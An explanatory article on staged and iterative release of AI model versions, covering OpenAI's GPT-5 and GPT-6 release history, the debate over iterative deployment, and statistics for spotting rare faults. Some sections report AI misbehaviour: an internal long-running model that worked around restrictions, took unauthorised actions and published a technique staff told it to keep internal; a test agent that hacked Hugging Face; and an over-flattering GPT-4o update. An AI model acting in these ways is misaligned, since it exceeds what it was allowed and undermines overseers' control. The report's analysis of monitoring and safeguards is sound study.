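# Staged deployment of successive AI model versions and what developers learn from real-world use

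## How are successive versions of one model released?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, release them in successive versions. A company trains a model, lets a limited group use it, and then opens it to more people. Some weeks or months later, it releases another version that behaves differently in some respects. This practice is generally called staged deployment. When a company releases in steps so that people's use of the model at each step informs the next, the practice is usually called iterative deployment.

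Laboratory tests cover only part of what people will do with a model, so every release produces new information, such as complaints, surprising uses, and faults that nobody had thought to test for. How much of that information a company can use depends partly on the release interval, the time between one version's release and the next. The interval affects what anyone can observe, whether the lessons arrive in time for the next version, how easily engineers can trace a fault to one change, and whether an older version is still available if they need to return to it. These effects all depend on what counts as a "version", which is less clear than the names make it seem.

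### From a training run to a version

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn input into output. Training sets the weights in two phases. In the first, pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

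Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model responds. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that it imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores may come from people, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

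During training, the program saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Engineers keep them so that a run that crashes can resume, and also as candidates for release. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, while post-training an existing base usually costs much less. A company can therefore post-train the same base several times, changing the examples or the scoring to produce a different candidate each time. In an August 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI said it was constantly working on one model by adding good data, removing bad data and trying new research methods, guided by user feedback and internal tests.

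A checkpoint becomes a version when the company releases it to users, under a new name or as an update to an existing one. The company can choose which checkpoint to release shortly before launch. Before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it gave outside reviewers early access, and some complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch and that some reviewers had probably missed them. The changes may have been to the weights or only to the software around them, but in either case some of the published reviews may describe a system the public never used.

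### Snapshots and aliases

Many people use these models in other companies' products, which send requests through an application programming interface (API). Each request has to name a model. A snapshot is a dated version with its own exact name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and its weights are meant to stay fixed. An alias is a general name, such as gpt-5, that the provider can point to a newer snapshot.

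On 13 January 2026, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI pointed the alias of a voice model, gpt-realtime-mini, to a snapshot dated 15 December 2025. Any product that used the alias switched models that day without any change to its code. Customers who wanted the old behaviour had to request gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06.

Some aliases are meant to point to different models over time. The alias chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses for ordinary conversation, and OpenAI changed that model on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. The company recommends other names for products that need stability, though it confusingly calls chat-latest a "snapshot" in the same notices. An alias can also select one member of a model family. For example, gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol.

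A fixed snapshot keeps the model's weights the same, but the inference stack, the hardware and code that run the model, can still change. On 3 February 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and said, "Model and model weights are unchanged."

Snapshots are also retired eventually. OpenAI sorts its API models into active, deprecated (still usable, with a retirement date) and shut down. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. But its schedule lists three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On the company's forum, a customer asked in *Clarification needed* whether the alias gpt-5-mini would remain available after its dated snapshot was shut down. OpenAI lists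 both for shutdown on 11 December 2026. Retirement therefore also limits rollback, the return of users to an earlier version or setting.

Other large developers use similar methods. In 2025 Anthropic included a date in each Claude model's full name, as in claude-sonnet-4-20250514, and also offered shorter aliases. It promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In its Gemini API documentation that year, Google distinguished between stable, preview, and "latest" model names. It switched the "latest" names to each new release after two weeks' notice.

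### Two senses of "staged"

A company can stage the release of a single version by widening its audience in steps. Staff usually try it first, then invited testers. The company may next run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions during the same period, so that differences in the results are likely to come from the versions rather than the users or the date. It then begins a gradual rollout, sending a small share of traffic to the new version and increasing that share until it reaches 100%. Some companies keep a holdback group of users on the old version after the release so that they can still compare the two.

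OpenAI staged both who could use GPT-6 Astra and what the model would do for them. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after it determined that the model's hacking ability might reach the "critical" threshold in the company's safety framework. On 3 September 2026 it gave a limited set of organisations access, with paying ChatGPT customers and API users to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use the strongest cybersecurity functions.

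Minor updates are rolled out faster. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* that OpenAI's June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant went to paying users first and was due to reach free users within a day. Such a short rollout protects servers from a sudden load, but gives developers little time to notice a problem among paying users before free users get the update.

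"Staged" can also mean that the company releases a succession of versions and treats each as a step towards the next. Most real releases combine this with a widening audience, and an older version can still be reaching new users after its successor has appeared. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show this happening in September and October 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September in the coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol began to arrive in the same two products on 29 September, starting with Pro subscribers. Ordinary chat did not get a model named GPT-6 Sol until eight days later, on 7 October, and then only for paying users. Free users were to start on the smaller GPT-6 Luna the next day.

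A staged rollout shortens the time a version serves its full audience before the next one replaces it. Suppose a company sends 1% of traffic to version B on a Monday, 10% on Thursday and 100% on the following Monday. If version C replaces B two weeks after B's first day, the release interval is 14 days, but B has served its full audience for only seven days.

### The GPT-5 and GPT-6 series

OpenAI's recent models are a good example because the company publishes dated notices for most changes. Its "Instant" models reply at once, while its "Thinking" models first work through the problem. From GPT-5.6 onward, the word after the number identifies a model within a family whose members differ in ability and price. Luna is the cheapest, followed by Terra and then Sol. Astra, which arrived with GPT-6, ranks above them.

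The dates below come from OpenAI's changelog, release notes and deprecation schedule. The newest entry comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and its day from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The table dates each new version number from its first API release, except GPT-5.3, which appeared in Codex on 5 February 2026 and in the API on 24 February.

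| Date | Event | Kind | Days since previous new number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | New number | – |
| 3 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Instant: responses to users in distress | Same-name update | |
| 13 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 | New number | 98 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | New number | 28 |
| 10 Jan, 3 and 4 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking: thinking time | Same-name updates | |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 (as GPT-5.3-Codex) | New number | 56 |
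| 10 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: tone and clarity | Same-name update | |
| 13 Feb 2026 | GPT-5 leaves ChatGPT | Retirement | |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | New number | 28 |
| 11 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.1 leaves ChatGPT | Retirement | |
| 16 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: follow-up tone | Same-name update | |
| 24 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | New number | 50 |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant: style and length | Same-name update | |
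| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant: conversation | Same-name update | |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | New number | 76 |
| 6 Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, in ordinary chat only | Same-name update | |
| 3 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 (as GPT-6 Astra) | New number | 56 |
| 25 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna: image fault repaired | Same-name update | |
| 29 Sept 2026 | GPT-6.1 (as GPT-6.1 Sol) | New number | 26 |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | New number | 49 |
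| 11 Dec 2026 | GPT-5 due to leave the API | Retirement | |

Ten version numbers appeared in 467 days, at intervals of 26 to 98 days, with a median of 50. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a release. In the Sol line, GPT-6.1 replaced GPT-6 after seven days, and GPT-6.2 followed 49 days later. Astra went straight from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 after 75 days.

For ordinary chat, updates that keep a model's name matter as much as new version numbers. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and updated it 13 days later to cut teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default on 5 May, and the older model stayed available to paying subscribers for three more months, according to NDTV. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant 23 days after it became the default, and again 27 days after that.

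Retirement dates also vary by product. GPT-5 was available in ChatGPT for 190 days and will have been available in the API for 491 when it is retired there. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, existing conversations continued with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 models, so a single conversation could involve more than one version.

### What can change while the name stays the same

The weights are the most obvious part of a model to change between versions. OpenAI's Instant updates changed them, as did the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering. One name can also cover two versions at once. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave ordinary chat a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday conversation and left the version in Work and Codex as it was (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). From that day, two people reporting a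 fault in "GPT-5.6 Sol" might have been using different models.

A company can change a model's behaviour without further training by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI did this on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

Another setting is thinking time, which users of GPT-5.2 Thinking could choose from levels that included Light, Standard and Extended. OpenAI lowered Light and Standard on 10 January 2026, after observing that users preferred faster answers, and mistakenly lowered Extended too. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended on 4 February. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended to get more careful answers got less thinking than before. OpenAI described all three changes in a single entry on 4 February.

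Developers also change the harness, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and settings. OpenAI's 28 May update to GPT-5.5 Instant changed the model's style and also removed canvas, a separate window for writing and code. On 30 October, OpenAI changed its service for building agents so that, by default, it condenses the earlier part of a long session while the agent keeps working.

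Faults can also arise in the processing between the user and the model's weights. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that converts a picture into a form the model can use. The bug had made both models worse at understanding images, so image tests run before the fix partly reflected the bug. OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their tests. GPT-6.1 Sol came out four days after the fix.

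A provider can also alter the answers people get without changing any model, by sending their messages to a different one. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a system that switched automatically between models, and by October 2025 it was using particular models to answer messages that showed acute distress. It also keeps fallback models for people who exceed their usage limits. On 6 July 2026 it replaced one of these with GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which users could not select from the menu. On 14 September it ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety purposes.

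Between 10 January and 10 February 2026, OpenAI made at least six changes under the name GPT-5.2: three to thinking time, one to a system prompt, one to the API's inference stack and one to the Instant model itself. Few users encountered all six, since some applied only to ChatGPT and one only to the API. But if a user in mid-February noticed a regression (a behaviour that is worse in a new version than in the old one), the name "GPT-5.2" would be little help with attribution, which means establishing which version or change caused the problem.

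### What the number leaves out

A version number does not indicate whether two versions share a pretrained base. Models that share a base are more likely to share knowledge and some faults, so experience with one is a better guide to the other. GPT-6.1 Sol was released seven days after GPT-6 Sol, which is too little time to complete a new pretraining run. The two could still have different bases, because a company can train two models in parallel and release them a week apart.

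Occasional details in OpenAI's notices suggest that a model's name is not a reliable guide to how much has changed. In June 2025 OpenAI introduced o3-pro as a new model but explained that it used the same underlying model as o3 and thought for longer. In January 2025 it had moved the end date of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 without changing the name, so at least some of the training was new. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to combine the training systems of its coding models and of GPT-5, a larger change of method than a step from 5.2 to 5.3 would suggest.

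Models that share a version number and release date may still have different training data. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol*, a software directory entry and therefore a weak source, lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 1 June 2026, two weeks later than GPT-6.2 Astra's.

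## Why release a model in small steps?

In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman recalled that iterative deployment was "quite controversial" at first and said it had since become the industry standard. Supporters of the practice argue that tests before release miss behaviours that show up in use, that small steps limit the damage from a mistake, and that society needs time to adapt to each new level of ability. Many critics accept that tests miss some behaviours but dispute how far this justifies releasing a model to the public.

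### The case for small steps

The argument about tests draws on OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, which it opened to outside developers in June 2020, starting with a small private group. Staff had worried most about influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway people with misleading content. Past operations had relied on long articles written by people, so OpenAI capped the length of the model's output.

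OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of users who were misusing its model, often in ways it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. A pilot study found that the length cap had little effect on rule-breaking. Published test sets also helped little, partly because some used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those real customers wrote. The account gives no rates, and it comes from a company that was selling access to the model. Still, staff testing for propaganda would probably not have found the medical spam if customers had not been using the model. Miles Brundage and Jan Leike, two of the paper's eight authors, later left OpenAI and criticised its approach to safety.

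OpenAI made the other two arguments in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to deploy weaker systems first so that it would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". A gradual transition would also let people see the benefits and drawbacks, and let governments put rules in place while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan without experience.

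In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) extended the argument about adaptation to defence. He argued, for example, that as models get better at hacking, people need to use them quickly to secure important software. He also wrote that iterative deployment was not meant to be OpenAI's only safety strategy.

Releasing models in smaller steps can leave people less time to adapt to each one. Suppose, as a simplification, that a company's models improve at a steady rate *r* and that it releases one every *T* days. Each release is then a step of size *r* × *T*. Halving the interval halves the step, but it also halves the time that users, regulators and the company's own staff have with each version. The company can have both smaller steps and more time only by lowering *r*, the rate of improvement, and much of the disagreement about iterative deployment is about that rate.

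### GPT-2 and what it showed

OpenAI first tried a stepped release with GPT-2, an early language model. It announced in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019 that it would withhold the full model because of concerns about malicious use and release a much smaller one. It then released larger versions about every three months. The sizes below are given in parameters, which are mostly the model's weights. The credibility scores come from a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people to rate text from models of different sizes.

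| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Times the previous size | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | – |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 6.91 |

Four research groups studied GPT-2 between releases. In August, OpenAI said that their findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the largest version. By November, the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, and the largest version's text was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, which made OpenAI more inclined to release it. Although other organisations had released larger models since August, OpenAI finished the sequence to give other developers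 a complete example of a staged release.

The GPT-2 release differed from today's practice in two ways. The full model already existed in February, so what OpenAI learned from releasing the smaller versions could only help it decide whether to release the full model, not improve that model's training. OpenAI also published the weights at each step, and it could not take them back once people had downloaded them.

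MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that researchers disagreed about whether OpenAI was being sensible or seeking publicity. OpenAI revisited the argument in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, in which case the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems, such as GPT-2, with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for. It now expected continuous progress, in which a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one.

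Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected to this history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he thought the post treated concerns as alarmist, and favoured continuing to release, unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers".

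OpenAI appears to have softened the passage soon after publishing it. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version in which the company "didn't release" GPT-2 and describes its caution as "disproportionate". The later text says "initially didn't release" and "outsized" instead. In 2026 Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. He thus conceded much of Brundage's point about the history, but not Brundage's view that the caution was justified.

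As Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI could not have known the outcome in February 2019, so the lack of visible misuse does not settle whether its caution was justified. Brundage's view of the burden of proof was based more on an attitude he read into the post than on a rule it stated, and the same post says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. OpenAI has since moved some way towards his position. It said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about the risk, though OpenAI described that standard as an aspiration.

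### A failure in limited use

The strongest recent evidence that tests miss important behaviour comes from a model that OpenAI had not released to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods and monitored what it did. The model sometimes worked around restrictions and took unauthorised actions in situations where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

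The company paused access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and can pause the work and alert the user. Users could also see more clearly what the model had done.

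OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

This is a good example of the process working, but OpenAI published no counts. The replays were also inexact, because the model's behaviour varies between runs and engineers could not perfectly recreate the original conditions. OpenAI chose the replayed tasks from failures it already knew about. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford described the general problem in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a September 2026 collection of comments on a later decision by OpenAI to stop a release. He said that training a model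 to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the cause, so developers need evidence from outside those tests. OpenAI reports evidence of this kind, that better results on the new tests went with safer behaviour in actual use, but it gives no figures for that either.

Because all of this happened among OpenAI's own staff, it is better evidence for widening a model's audience slowly than for releasing many versions to the public. Staff could discover that the model was too persistent by giving it their own work, but they could not have discovered the market for medical spam that way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

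### Who bears the harm?

If a company learns from failures in public use, some users experience those failures. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public", which no other industry would be allowed to do. Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neural science, called the approach an excuse to release things without first checking them properly in isolation.

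OpenAI replies that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If so, a developer that skips the small release will find the remaining faults in a large one, where they affect more people. This is a convincing reason to start small when faults are unknown, but not a reason to release a model with a known fault. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI was right to withhold a model that had missed its safety threshold. He compared it to a car whose maker knows the brakes sometimes fail, and said nobody would ask whether such a car should be sold.

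Chaudhry's comparison with other industries is partly unfair, since carmakers also discover defects after sale and drug trials expose people to unknown risks. But people in a drug trial agree to take part, and someone other than the manufacturer reviews the trial first. A person who gets a new chatbot version in a gradual rollout usually did not ask for it. Starting with fewer users reduces the total harm but does not solve the problem of consent. Barez proposes independent oversight, so that a decision to release or stop does not depend only on the company's voluntary process.

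### Testing time and competition

Frequent releases can leave less time for testing. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he said its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticising the company's priorities generally, but frequent releases make that kind of pressure more likely. Solaiman (2023) wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that substantial research on how a system affects people generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. The median gap between OpenAI's recent numbered versions is 50 days. Some research can continue across several versions, but much of it will describe a model that most users no longer have.

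Releases also influence other companies. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off investment and competition, and that once developers routinely release models as soon as they are ready, each company's habit affects the others' decisions. OpenAI raised a similar concern in 2023, when it said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the downsides, including "accelerating an unsafe race", outweighed the benefits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on 6 September 2026, three days after GPT-6 Astra came out. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

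One answer is that a company can release in steps and still slow down, as OpenAI did that summer. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Another answer is that one company's restraint may not delay the technology by much. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2 on their own.

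Nobody can observe what other companies would have done without ChatGPT, so the effect on competition is hard to measure. The effect on testing is easier to judge, since a company can publish how long it tested each version and which tests it dropped or shortened.

### Does a small change in training produce a small change in behaviour?

Learning from one version helps with the next only if the two behave similarly. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI could always work that way, because some of its new systems might differ a lot from earlier ones. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but he expects "phase changes", points at which precautions that worked on earlier models stop working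 or no longer match the danger. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

GPT-2 offers some evidence that small steps bring small changes. Doubling the model from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters raised its credibility score by only 0.19 points. But this is one measure of one ability, and comparing models of different sizes gives little evidence of how further training would change a single model.

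There are also clear counterexamples. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o kept the model's name but changed its manner so much that the company withdrew the update. The long-running model of 2026 kept going where its predecessors had stopped. That case shows that an earlier model's good behaviour can depend on a weakness that developers are working to remove, in this case giving up easily. It does not show that a small change in training would have had the same effect, because the change may have been large.

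For a fixed input, a small enough change in a language model's weights produces only a small change in the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. But a short training run can have a large effect on how the model responds, and small differences can build up over a long task.

In a made-up example, one model tries again after 80% of its failed attempts and its successor after 90%. In a short test with three failures in a row, the first model keeps trying through all three 51% of the time and the successor 73% of the time. In a long task with 20 failures in a row, the figures are about 1% and 12%, so the successor is more than ten times as likely to keep going. If persistence leads to trouble only near the end of long tasks, short tests will make the step to the successor look much safer than it is.

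Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that testing AI agents one at a time cannot always predict what a group of them will do, because the size of the group can change the outcome. Even a version with very small changes could therefore behave differently once customers run many copies together.

None of these cases is a controlled experiment. In a controlled experiment, researchers would train several versions from one checkpoint, with progressively larger changes, and measure the same behaviours in each, including on long tasks. Until someone runs that experiment on the kind of update companies release, it is safer to check each time whether neighbouring versions behave similarly. Developers seem to expect this to get harder. Altman wrote that emergent behaviours, abilities or habits that nobody deliberately trained, will become increasingly difficult to predict.

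### Failures that cannot be undone

A small step limits damage only if the developer can reverse it. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, which ended the staged rollout.

Information can escape in the same way. While OpenAI was testing the long-running model, the model published a new training technique that staff had told it to share only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited the technique. This disclosure was harmless, but a quick withdrawal would not have contained a dangerous one any better.

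Mowshowitz answers the objection by distinguishing open releases, in which anyone can download the weights, from closed ones, in which the company runs the model and can switch it off. He thinks developers can be much more aggressive with closed releases and still act responsibly, because they have better options if something goes wrong. OpenAI has proposed similar limits, such as giving risky models only to trusted users, or releasing tools developed by a model instead of the model itself.

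Starting small works less well for models that can act on other computers. It limits harm only to the extent that fewer users means less possible harm, which is roughly true of a chatbot that gives bad advice but much less true of an agent that can break into other organisations' systems. The damage from such an agent depends mostly on how well the company contains it. In July 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI officials were caught unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). The public did not have access to the agent.

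### When do many small releases teach more?

Suppose one company keeps a single version in use for 200 days, while another releases four versions over the same period, each in use for 50 days. If every fault shows up within ten days, the second company learns more, because it can correct faults in one version and check in the next whether the corrections worked. If a fault takes 100 days to show up, the first company finds it, but the second does so only if the fault persists across versions and staff combine the evidence, which they cannot do if the versions behave too differently.

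So the second company needs successive versions to behave alike, and it has to measure how similar they are, because version numbers are a poor guide. Faults have to appear early enough to change the next version, and staff have to know what to change. The company also has to be able to repair the worst failure at each step, because learning about an irreversible failure sooner does not help the people it has already harmed.

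The company also has to be willing to stop. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if developers use it partly to decide when to stop. OpenAI paused when the long-running model misbehaved, and that pause led to the new tests and safeguards. If it had kept to a fixed schedule, it would have seen the same failures but had less time to respond.

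## What can a short period of use reveal about a version?

In a few weeks of use, a developer can learn a lot about faults that are common and appear at once. Rare faults take many more messages to find, and some harms take longer to develop than most versions stay in service. The fault in the April 2025 GPT-4o update was common and immediate, but it probably raised the scores that OpenAI was using to judge the update.

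### How many messages does it take to see a rare fault?

Suppose a fault occurs in a proportion *p* of messages, and that one message has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single message is free of the fault is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* messages are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once needs enough messages to bring that figure down to 5%:

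(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Statisticians call the reverse of this calculation the rule of three. If a developer checks *n* messages and finds no case of the fault, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the rule when no patient in a trial has had a suspected side effect.

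For example, a fault that occurs in 0.003% of messages would appear about 3 times in every 100,000. A service that handles 10 million messages a day and sends 1% of them to a new version would collect 100,000 messages from that version in one day. If the company released the version to everyone, the fault would occur about 300 times a day.

The calculation that makes one day at 1% look like a good test assumes that somebody recognises the fault when it occurs. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with side effects. When a study finds none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough its detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. A chatbot's wrong answers often look much like its right ones, so a developer can collect plenty of messages and still miss the fault.

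### Telling two versions apart

Seeing a fault once does not show that the new version is worse, since the old one may have the same fault. The developer has to compare how often the fault occurs in each version.

If a rare fault has a true rate *p*, the rate that a developer observes in *n* messages varies by chance, with a variance of about *p*/*n*. When two versions each handle *n* messages, the variance of the difference between their observed rates is about (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/*n*. The square root of that figure is the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance alone. To be fairly sure of detecting a real difference, the developer needs it to be several standard errors wide. Solving for *n* gives:

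*n* ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The first constant, z_α/2, depends on how often the developer will accept a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The second, z_β, depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. *Statistical primer* lists the usual values, about 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. Their sum is 2.80, and its square is 7.84. The formula is the rare-event case of the general formula in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*.

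Suppose, again as an illustration, that the old version has 10 faults per 100,000 messages and the new one has 15. The sum of the rates is 0.00025 and the square of their difference is 0.0000000025, so *n* is 7.84 × 100,000, or about 784,000 messages per version. At 100,000 messages a day, which is 1% of the imaginary service's traffic, that takes eight days. Smaller differences take much longer:

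| Faults per 100,000 messages, old and new | Messages needed per version | Days at 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 235,000 | 2.4 |
| 10 and 15 | 784,000 | 7.8 |
| 10 and 12.5 | 2.8 million | 28 |
| 10 and 11 | 16.5 million | 165 |

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains that halving the difference to be detected generally quadruples the required sample size. The increase in the table is slightly smaller because the new version's rate also falls.

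A company can shorten the wait by comparing the 1% with all of the remaining traffic instead of an equal-sized group. This measures the old version's rate almost exactly, so the comparison of 10 with 15 takes about 474,000 messages on the new version, or just under five days. The company can also give the new version more traffic. At 10%, even the equal-sized comparison takes less than a day. The new version still handles 784,000 messages and produces about 39 more faults than the old one would, so the faster test does no more harm if staff stop it on time. But they have less time to react if the new version has a much worse fault than the one they are counting.

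These figures also depend on the company counting faults perfectly. Staff can't read 784,000 messages, so a program would have to flag the suspicious ones. Suppose it catches every real case but also wrongly flags one message in 1,000. The company would then be comparing 110 flags per 100,000 messages with 115. That would take about 7.1 million messages per version, or 71 days at 1% of traffic, which is longer than the usual gap between OpenAI's numbered versions. Staff could cut this back to eight days by reading the roughly 1,800 flagged messages from both versions and discarding the false ones.

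### Many messages from the same people

Companies usually assign people to a version, and one person's messages tend to resemble each other. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal dispute on Monday will probably ask about it again on Tuesday and may get the same bad advice. Developers then learn less about the version from the second message than they would from a new person's message.

Statisticians correct for this with a multiplier called the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of messages per person and ρ is the correlation between messages from the same person, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are all alike. If each person sends 20 messages during the test and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The test in the illustration would then need about 1.5 million messages instead of 784,000, and 15 days instead of eight. Keeping the same people in the test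 for longer helps less and less, because with ρ at 0.05, one person's messages never count for more than 20 independent ones.

A short test is especially likely to miss faults that appear only with certain people. If a fault appears only in conversations with one person in 10,000, perhaps someone who is becoming delusional, a test with 100,000 messages from 5,000 users has a 61% chance of including no such person. A rollout that begins with paying subscribers, as some of OpenAI's have, may leave out some kinds of user almost entirely.

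### Harms that take longer than the version lasts

Having more users does not help a developer detect a harm that takes longer to appear than the version stays in service. The number of cases a developer can expect to see by day *t* is *N* × *p* × *F*(*t*), where *N* is the number of users, *p* is the share who will eventually suffer the harm, and *F*(*t*) is the share of those cases that have appeared by day *t*. If *F*(*t*) is still zero when the next version arrives, that number is zero, however large *N* is.

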